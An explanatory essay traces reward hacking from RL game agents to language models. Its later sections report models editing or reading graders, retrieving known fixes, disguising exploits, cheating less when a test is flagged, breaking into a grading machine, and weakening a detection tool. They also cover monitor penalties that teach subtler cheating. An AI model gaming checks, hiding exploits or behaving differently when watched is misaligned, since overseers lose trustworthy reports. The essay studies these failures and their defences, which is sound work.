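In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players try to finish ahead of the other boats, and they earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score in 2016, and its researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*.

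The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent was better at collecting points. A player who cared only about the score could have stayed in the lagoon too, much as Destiny players stayed outside their cave.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which can happen when a shaping reward isn't potential-based. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent probably wouldn't have gone in circles. Awarding points for each target only once per race would also have ended the loop.

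### Who decided to camp in NetHack?

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a character has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which players call ascending. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so an agent rewarded only for that would almost never get a reward. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which adapted the game for training agents, therefore includes a task in which the reward at each step is the increase in the game's score. Early in the game, the score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels.

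In 2021, researchers ran a contest to build a program that could win NetHack. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels, killing monsters for points instead of working towards the amulet. In the contest report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) place more of the responsibility on the entrants. They write that many teams "indulged in strategies that optimised in-game score" at the expense of going deeper, and that some intentionally kept their agents on the top levels. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs with no neural network. The best entry in the neural category used a network only for fighting, and hand-written rules decided when to fight, eat or explore.

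The ranking rules encouraged caution. The organisers ranked entries by games won, then by median score (the score that half of an entry's games exceed). No entry won a game, so the median decided the order. The contest also made each program play every type of character, including weak ones such as the tourist.

Suppose a weak character always scores 1,500 by staying near the entrance. If it goes deeper, it scores 30,000 in one game out of 20 and 800 in the other 19. Going deeper raises its average to 2,260 points but lowers its median to 800. A team that wanted to place well would keep this character near the entrance, even though it has to go deeper to win. Characters that didn't explore could also run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this helps explain why so many starved.

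The winning program, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. A character needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, and human players who ascend average about 7 million. But the score doesn't measure skill perfectly even among experts, some of whom try to win with as few points as possible.

AutoAscend's strategy resembled the useful hour at the goblin camp. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), it stayed on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined 3,402 of its games and found that in some it spent a very long time on the first level and never went much further, while in others it descended rapidly, as far as dungeon level 11. The first group probably includes many games in which the character died before it was strong enough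 to leave. A long stay near the entrance could therefore be preparation for the descent, so it doesn't by itself show that a program was farming.

### What agents learned from NetHack's score

*Motif* (2023) gives better evidence of what an agent learns from the score when nobody writes its strategy. An agent trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon instead of camping. It collected points for new levels and the gold it found there, but its character wasn't yet strong enough to survive. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so a few very good games can make up for many early deaths, whereas in the contest a few very good games did little for a team.

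The same agent, which was trained on score, learned to kill its pet and did so in 99.4% of games. NetHack characters start with a pet that helps them fight. Killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the character could have killed for points.

*Motif* tested a different source of reward. The researchers gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages that appear during play, such as "The door opens" and "It's solid stone", and asked which one suggested more progress. They used its answers to train a reward function, which gave an agent points for the messages it encountered. An agent trained only on these points killed more monsters, survived longer and ended with a higher game score than the agent trained on the score. It killed its pet in 33% of games, though the figure varied widely between training runs.

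To prevent farming, the researchers divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance was worth an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repeats would add only about 20% to the first reward. This is a steeper version of the diminishing returns that game designers use. When they removed this discount, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with weapons and armour that the software gave it no way to pick up.

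### Hallucinating the goal

The *Motif* researchers also trained their agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent got 50 points for reaching the Oracle, in addition to the rewards based on Llama 2's preferences. It succeeded in about 30% of games, or 40% in Dharna and colleagues' account. Earlier methods had made almost no progress on this task without examples of human play. But when the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level.

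The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold, which made other monsters appear on the screen as random creatures. The agent then approached a monster and waited without attacking it. If the agent stayed alive and the monster happened to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wore off, the software recorded a success, because it checked only what the neighbouring character looked like.

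The researchers fixed the task by counting a success only if the character wasn't hallucinating. The agent could still find the real Oracle, but less often. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle even under the original, faulty check.

*Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can lead to bad behaviour together even if neither does so alone. An agent rewarded only for reaching the Oracle didn't discover the trick. But that agent made almost no progress at all, so it may have lacked the skill to survive until it met a yellow mold. The check was faulty in both cases, and the additional reward produced an agent capable of exploiting it.

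More skill doesn't always have this effect. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project in which an agent learned Minecraft from videos of people playing and then from rewards for obtaining items. The agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the window at the right moment. It received the reward but couldn't use the item, so it never learned to make the tools that depended on it. A version with extra training on the first minutes of human play avoided this problem. The researchers suspected that this version could already make a real crafting table, which led to later rewards that the fake one couldn't provide.

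### Damaging the same shield twice

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier in the army. To give the agents feedback before the end of a battle, the designers rewarded them for reducing enemies' health and shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

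If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it immediately gives 150 points. Letting the shields recover fully twice before killing it gives 250. A player who wants to win wouldn't do this, because the enemy can keep shooting while its shields recover. The designers patched the exploit. One way to do this is to subtract points when a shield recovers, so that only lasting damage earns points.

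Agents also found an exploit when they were trained without the intermediate rewards. In early experiments, they learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their soldiers. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. Results improved, and the team thought training was going well. The reward accurately measured winning, but the agents could win without learning to fight. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

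### Flowers, levels and healing in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, sends the player across a large world to catch and train creatures. Peter Whidden, an independent researcher, wanted his agent to explore, so he rewarded it for reaching new screens. His program stored small copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. The agent soon left its starting room, then stopped in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and people. The animations kept producing slightly different screens, so standing there earned reward more easily than walking to the next town. Whidden then required a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

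Whidden invented this reward, but Pokémon also has its own experience points and levels. He later co-wrote *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which tested several rewards on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent got 2 points for each event, such as defeating a trainer or completing a step of a quest, and 0.005 for each new map coordinate it reached, which animated flowers couldn't produce. It also got points when its Pokémon recovered health, because healing helps a player continue.

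The reward for levels was designed to discourage grinding. If L is the combined level of all the Pokémon in the agent's party, the reward is

0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4).

Each level up to a total of 22 is worth 0.5 points, and each one after that is worth 0.125. The researchers chose 22 as a reasonable strength for facing Misty, the second major opponent. Past 22, the agent needs 16 levels to earn as much as it gets from a single event.

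The researchers trained five agents for each version of the rewards and compared them with 30 games played by skilled humans. The standard agent starts with a Pokémon called Squirtle. Brock is the first major opponent, and Cerulean City comes after a long cave.

| Player or agent | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Average number of heals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human players | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 |
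| Standard agent | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 |
| No reward for levels | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 |
| No reward for healing | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 |
| Ten times the reward for new places | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Starts with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
| Starts with Bulbasaur, no reward for healing | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 |

The agents that started with Bulbasaur, another Pokémon, learned to farm the healing reward. In the cave they fought wild Zubats. Bulbasaur and Zubat can both heal themselves by draining the opponent's health, so a battle could go on almost forever. When Bulbasaur was nearly beaten, the agents visited a healing centre for another reward. In some runs with other settings, the agents fought wild Pokémon near their home town and went back to their character's mother to heal.

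The healing reward counted gains in health but ignored losses, the same mistake that made the bicycle agent ride in circles. Subtracting points for damage would have made the loop worthless. The researchers tried removing the reward, which helped Bulbasaur but caused problems for the standard agent. Visiting a healing centre also sets where a player restarts after losing. Without the reward, agents stopped visiting the centres and had to walk back from the start of the game each time they lost.

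The level reward was unnecessary. Without it, agents completed an average of 4.6 of the seven tracked milestones, compared with 4.2 for the standard agent, and their strongest Pokémon reached about the same level. Results varied so much between runs that the difference in milestones could be due to chance. The agents still gained levels because the events that earned reward were mostly battles, which also give plenty of XP. Designers who want an agent to become stronger may therefore only need to reward something that requires strength.

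Part of the difficulty was that training heavily discounted distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 2 points that was 3,000 steps away counted for only about 0.0002, and beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps. When the researchers let agents choose their first Pokémon, the agents picked Charmander, a poor choice against Brock, because it took one fewer button press to reach than Squirtle, so the reward for choosing came slightly sooner.

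Researchers still encounter loops in this game. *PokeRL* (2026) describes agents that circled to collect shaping rewards, pressed the same button repeatedly or wandered around a small area without exploring it.

### When experience points helped

OpenAI Five, a team of five AI agents that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, was trained with rewards that included XP and gold. Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. Heroes gain XP and gold mostly by killing enemy heroes and weaker computer-controlled soldiers, and use them to become stronger. Because a match often lasts more than half an hour, OpenAI rewarded the agents for progress during the match as well as for winning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists these intermediate rewards, some of which appear below.

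| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 |
| Gaining one piece of gold | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Striking the final blow against a soldier | −0.16 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |

OpenAI subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy hero because the kill also brings a lot of XP and gold, which would otherwise make the total reward too large. For the same reason, it subtracted 0.16 for the final blow against a soldier, which brought the total reward for that blow down to about 0.4. A designer who adds up every reward that one action brings can notice when the action is rewarded twice, before an agent exploits it.

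OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so two teams that collected the same amount of XP would gain nothing from it. It multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of the match that had passed, so an experience point gained after half an hour was worth only about a fifth of one gained at the start. OpenAI did this because heroes become so powerful late in a match that training would otherwise have neglected the opening. The reduction also limits farming, because a hero that gained XP at a constant rate forever would earn no more reward than it would from about 20 minutes at the opening value.

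The other adjustment, a setting called team spirit, determined how much of each hero's reward went into a common pool, which the team then split equally. At a setting of 0.3, a hero who earned 1 point while the other four earned nothing would keep 0.76, and each of the others would get 0.06. At a setting of 1, all five heroes got the same reward no matter which of them collected the XP. OpenAI used lower values early in training, when the heroes were still learning to fight, and raised them later so that the agents would play for the team.

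The agent also earned points when a hero's health rose, but unlike in Pokémon Red, it lost points when health fell. OpenAI assigned a value to each level of health, with half health worth about 72% of full health, and the reward was the change in that value. A hero therefore couldn't gain points by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. The researchers based their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, though they noted that its guarantees don't apply to the full set.

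In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained agents only on whether they won or lost. These agents learned to consistently beat a hand-written program, but needed far more training than agents with the full set of rewards. They played the opening less effectively but coordinated fights better near the end. So the agents could learn Dota 2 without XP as a reward. The intermediate rewards as a group made training much faster, but OpenAI didn't test XP separately.

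Rewarding XP in Dota 2 was probably safer than rewarding targets in CoastRunners, because XP makes a hero stronger. OpenAI Five also trained mostly against copies of itself. A team that kept collecting XP when it should have been attacking would lose to an opponent that attacked, and the opponent improved as fast as the team did.

### Measuring progress without the score

After the NetHack contest, Hambro and colleagues recommended scoring future entries on achievements so that the ranking would better reflect progress. *BALROG* (2024), a set of six games for testing language models, based its NetHack measure on records of people playing the game. For each dungeon level and each experience level, its designers calculated how often human players who got that far went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached. Starting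 the game counts as 0% and winning as 100%. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%, though that result is now two years old.

If 5% of people who reach experience level 10 go on to win, an agent that reaches level 10 scores 5%. Piling up gold no longer helps, and neither does killing a pet unless it brings a new level. But an agent that reached level 10 by killing monsters near the entrance would also score 5%, even if it hadn't learned to survive deeper down. The percentages come from human players, who were presumably mostly trying to win and had learned other skills on the way to that level. An agent trained to raise the measure might reach the same level without those skills, which is another example of Goodhart's law. BALROG uses the measure to test models rather than to train them, which reduces that risk.

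Pleines and colleagues measured progress in Pokémon Red by milestones, such as reaching a city or beating Brock. An agent can reach each milestone only once per game, so the 399 heals did not improve Bulbasaur's result. Some milestones also earned reward during training, so the measure wasn't fully independent of the reward. Still, it clearly showed that an agent collecting reward in the cave had stopped making progress.

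In 2026, researchers often use a game's score alongside a separate measure of progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) rewards agents for changes in NetHack's score and calls the score a sensible proxy for step-to-step progress. It also reports the progress percentage from BALROG, a set of six games, because the score doesn't always match progress towards winning. Dungeon depth alone wouldn't be enough either, since a good player may return to earlier levels or explore a side branch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a teaching text, describes BALROG as popular and has readers build agents to play its games. Three of the six, including the puzzle game Baba Is AI, give 100 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Crafter, a survival game, counts milestones such as making a new tool.

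### How often does this happen?

Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes and conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. The anecdotes show that exploits occur in many kinds of systems, and often explain how they work. They can't show how often exploits occur, because the researchers chose surprising stories, and a boat that learned to race as intended wouldn't be included. The collection also doesn't report how many training runs the stories came from, so the 26 cases could have come from a hundred runs or a hundred thousand.

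The true number of exploits would be higher if some went undetected. The StarCraft team thought its agents were learning to fight until it watched them, and the success rate on NetHack's Oracle task looked like a breakthrough until the researchers examined the games. A project that reports only its final score could contain a similar exploit that nobody has noticed.

Pleines and colleagues come closer to giving a rate, although only for one game. With the standard settings and Squirtle as the starting Pokémon, their agents usually didn't farm healing. With Charmander, they did in at least one run in five. With Bulbasaur, farming was so common that no agent reached Cerulean City. The reward function was the same in all three cases, and only the starting Pokémon differed.

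## Do language models game their tests in the same way?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a computer can grade. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates. The model writes the function, and a grading program runs it on five lists and compares the results with the correct answers. The model gets a reward of 1 if all five match and 0 otherwise.

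The developers want a function that can sort any list of dates. Passing the test stands in for that, much as XP stands in for what a player has learned. But the model could write a function that just returns the five expected answers. If it can open the grader's files, it might copy the answers or change the grader so that everything passes. Each of these earns the same reward as a function that sorts correctly. A model can't farm one task the way a player farms a goblin camp, because the reward for each task is capped at 1, but it can reuse a trick on every task with the same weakness.

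Researchers later test the finished model on similar tasks, usually as an agent that can run commands and open files over many steps. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the model gets no reward for its score at this stage. Exploits in a test are therefore evidence of habits the model probably picked up in training.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, at about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR thought the main reason might be that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring program, though RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder.

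The hacks included changing the scoring program and finding the correct answer where the grader had stored it. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time. People who attempted the same tasks were paid for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR noted that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

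### Shortcuts in realistic work

METR mostly came across exploits while measuring something else. In 2026, several groups built tests or audits to count them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models technical jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job could be done honestly, but the workspace also allowed shortcuts. For example, a model could find the answers in a file meant for the grader, or invent the results of a step it had skipped.

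The software logged every command, and fixed rules flagged a run as an exploit if it matched one of six kinds of shortcut. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To check the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its design and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too. The exact rates may also be unreliable. Thaman reports rates below 1% for V3 on each kind of job, but with about 60 scored steps for each, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

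Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, the goblin camp became more attractive when the quest over the mountain pass grew riskier.

### Planting exploits in games

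*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) deliberately puts exploits into text games. Alongside a game such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, the agent gets a folder of files. One file might contain the solution, and another might show a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the agent may be able to read or add to its opponent's instructions. Because the researchers know where each exploit is, the software can record its use without anyone having to interpret what the agent did.

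The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model played each game 15 times, in five sets of three, and kept its memory of earlier plays in the same set. On average, 17.2% of sets included at least one exploit, and the rate for individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. A set with an exploit in one play counts the same as a set with exploits in all three, so the share of individual plays with an exploit could be as low as 5.7%.

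Models used some exploits far more often than others. They used the bugs in 34.8% of sets but tried to change an opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sets but opened the hidden solution in 10%. As in Thaman's study, most models used exploits more often as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

In a separate test of ten consecutive games of Wordle, models that had opened the solution file once almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the models may just have remembered where the file was. The researchers' method also can't find exploits that the designers didn't plant, which are the kind that the players in the earlier examples were good at finding.

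### Looking for cheats in long engineering jobs

OWE-Bench (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster, and gives agents between 4 and 18 hours for each. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. The researchers had language models review every trial, then checked each counted exploit by hand. They counted a trial as an exploit only if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. This included attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed.

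They found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. Only eight attempts earned any reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero. The true rate may be higher, because people checked the trials that the AI reviewers had flagged but didn't read all the others.

The same study found a much larger problem that mostly falls outside this definition. Agents could test their work on some cases but were graded on others they couldn't see. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two, scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

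Some of these agents made a program fast only on the examples they were given, which can be a trick or an honest failure to think of other cases. The researchers counted Argon's special shortcuts for the public test functions as an exploit, but the 18-point gap probably still includes many less obvious cases. It is also hard to tell a mistake from a trick in the date-sorting function. If it works only on lists like the five in the test, the result is similar whether the model stored the answers or just tested its work badly.

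### When the judges disagree

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faults in running software, such as a workplace chat system whose messages had slowed down. An AI judge rated how suspicious each of 3,000 trials on 20 tasks was, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as an attempt at reward hacking, such as looking for solution files. A score of at least 0.85 meant the agent had found a way to pass the checks without making the intended repair.

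Four judges scored the same 2,272 trials. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% as at least suspicious, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%. The share placed in the more serious category ranged from 0% for two of the judges to 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The judges often agreed on which trials looked more suspicious, but not on how suspicious a trial had to be before they flagged it. Fu and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate.

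### Why the rates don't line up

The table lists the four tests. The last column gives the range between models, except for Incident-Arena, where it gives the range between judges.

| Test | What counts as an exploit | Who decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | A run that matches one of six kinds of shortcut | Fixed rules | 0% to 13.9% |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Any use of a planted exploit in a set of three games | The game's software | 8.5% to 28.5% |
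| OWE-Bench | A deliberate attempt to score without doing the work | AI reviewers, then people | 0% to 5.3% |
| Incident-Arena | A suspicion score of at least 0.85 | AI judges | 0% to 3.2% |

Suppose an agent opens a file of answers but then solves the task honestly. The first two tests would count this as an exploit. In Incident-Arena, the result would depend on the judge. The agent couldn't have opened such a file in OWE-Bench, which kept the hidden cases in a separate system. Each rate therefore depends on the test's weaknesses as well as the model's habits.

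The tests also used different models. Those in Thaman's test had all been released by the end of 2025, while most of those in OWE-Bench were from 2026. The low rate in OWE-Bench doesn't show that newer models are more honest, because the rate can also depend on the tasks. METR had already found that the same model's rate was more than 43 times higher on one set of tasks than on another.

### Are newer models more honest?

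Comparing successive models on the same test is more useful. Anthropic gives its models programming problems that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by exploiting the test. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the test 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks).

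Later models seem to have improved further on some tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks that each contain a tempting exploit. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. peralice calls these results tentative. Fable 5.2 described some of its flagged solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. This hid what the solutions did, so the flags looked like grader mistakes until they were inspected more closely.

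Some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The author complains that the card doesn't estimate how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

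More capable models can also find exploits that earlier ones missed. SWE-bench Pro asks models to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in real software. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The model's scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access. A working programmer would be right to look up a known fix, but doing so is a problem here because the score is meant to measure whether the model can work one out.

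In an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. Its newer models cheat less than their predecessors on some of these tests, but the figures don't show how much of that improvement would carry over to work that doesn't look like a test.

### When the grader is itself a model

Many tasks, such as writing a clear summary or giving helpful advice, have no easy automatic test. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment that can score millions of answers, but it makes mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit during training.

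Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings to serve as proxies. As they selected or trained more strongly for a high proxy score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

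In one method, a language model writes several answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The true score R then roughly followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far this selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The number α sets how much selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It is back to zero when d is 10, although the proxy score is still rising. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, but the curve had a different shape. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more ratings, did better.

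In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. A similar pattern also occurs within a single job. Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour to improve finished work on two of their engineering tasks. In 92 of 384 runs, the work got worse on the hidden cases. In 80 of those 92, the score on the visible cases stayed the same or rose, so an agent watching that score would have had no reason to stop.

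### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also start to behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to use them, it also became more deceptive and more willing to help people with harmful aims in tests, though the training had never rewarded either behavior. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs.

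Standard safety training, which mostly uses conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The study shows that cheating can spread in this way, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers had chosen tasks with known weaknesses and told the model about the tricks. Thaman, who reviews this research, says the wider misbehaviour appeared in some evaluations and conditions. Thaman also cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on harmless-looking reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

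One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to the other tests. The researchers think a model learns from ordinary text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, so if it cheats when it shouldn't, training may strengthen both. With permission, the same action doesn't break a rule, just as a player isn't cheating anyone by using a cheat code that the designers provided for practice.

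This remedy, called inoculation prompting, limits the harm from exploits that developers have failed to remove. It doesn't improve the resulting programs, since a program that stores five answers still can't sort a sixth list of dates.

### Closing the loopholes

Developers can also make the tests harder to exploit, as game companies do with patches. Thaman hid the grader's files, protected the scoring program and checked that agents had completed each step. Without any change to the models, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed successfully hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The fall is large, but the 6.5% is higher than the 13 models' average of 4.6% in the main results, so the comparison must either use a different mix of runs or contain an error.

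OWE-Bench went further by grading the work in a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking code. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The designers also looked for loopholes to fix before using a task. They told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work, and sometimes showed them the grader's code.

Fu and colleagues show why such precautions are necessary. In an early version of Incident-Arena, they accidentally left out information that an agent needed to submit its work, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine instead of completing the task. The finished benchmark checks whether the software keeps working after an agent reports a repair. In one trial of this check, the researchers made a fault return about once a second, so that no repair could last. Agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the check rejected all 11. Those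 agents may not have been trying to cheat, because each had seen the software work for a moment.

Thaman expects such repairs to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. The repairs also take work for each new task, and developers train on far more tasks than any of these benchmarks contain. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

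### Punishing what a monitor catches

Developers could use a second model to look for cheating and subtract reward when it finds some, instead of repairing every test. Many exploits are easy to recognise because the model explains them. In Thaman's study, models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

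METR warns that penalties can make this worse. A model loses reward only when the monitor catches it, so training discourages obvious cheating but rewards cheating the monitor misses. METR cites research by OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect. Developers would then see fewer exploits without knowing whether the model had stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. METR prefers to use the monitor to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring program, without penalizing the model.

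Monitors also flag agents that haven't cheated. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes detectors built for agents in arcade games, simulated robots and other small environments. About 22% of the episodes the detectors flagged contained no hacking, and the detectors missed about 18% of the real hacks. A penalty based on these detectors would punish some legitimate behavior, much as Battlefield's crackdown on farms took XP from ordinary servers.

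Shihab and colleagues' fixes reduced hacking by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. They found this trade-off harder to manage in more realistic simulations, where conditions changed and agents adapted. None of their agents was a language model, so these figures are only a rough guide to what chatbot developers should expect.

### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer can also keep a second set of tests that the model never trains on and can't see while it works. In the date-sorting example, the grader might reward the model for sorting five lists correctly, and the developers might check the function on 500 others. This doesn't prevent exploits, but it shows when the training score has stopped measuring the right thing. Without hidden cases, OWE-Bench would have given its three strongest comparable models an average of 64 points instead of 48, and ranked Gemini 4 Argon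 fifth instead of eighth.

Asking the agents to be more careful did not raise their scores on the hidden cases. In the experiment with the extra hour, the researchers told half of the agents to check each change on the visible cases and to keep the original if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted their original work far more often (18% of runs, against 3%), but they were still checking their work against the same visible cases that had misled them before.

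Hidden tests lose their value if developers use them too often. A company that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best hidden score is selecting for that score, even though no version was trained on the tests. With twenty versions, some of the winner's lead will be luck or a quirk that suits those tests. The company would need to test the model on new cases to find out how much.

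## Does a metric have to be known before it can be gamed?

A person or a program can find an exploit without knowing the metric, just by noticing which actions bring more reward. A measure can also stop tracking its goal when nobody is trying to game it. Yet it is commonly believed that gaming begins once people know what counts, and Manheim states this belief in his advice on secret metrics: "If the metric is not known to participants, they cannot game it." He goes on to explain why secrets leak, but his claim is too strong even if the metric stays secret. The belief is also hard to reconcile with hidden tests, if even they can give a misleading score.

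### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four forms, according to what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

The regressional form arises because picking the highest scores on an inexact measure also favors the luckiest. Suppose a guild, a lasting team of players, recruits whoever earned the most XP last week. XP depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as finding a den that nobody else is hunting. If skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then players who earned 6,000 XP more than average owe about 3,000 of that to luck. The guild still gets better players than it would by choosing at random, but they will probably earn less next week. This happens even if no player knows that the guild is looking at XP.

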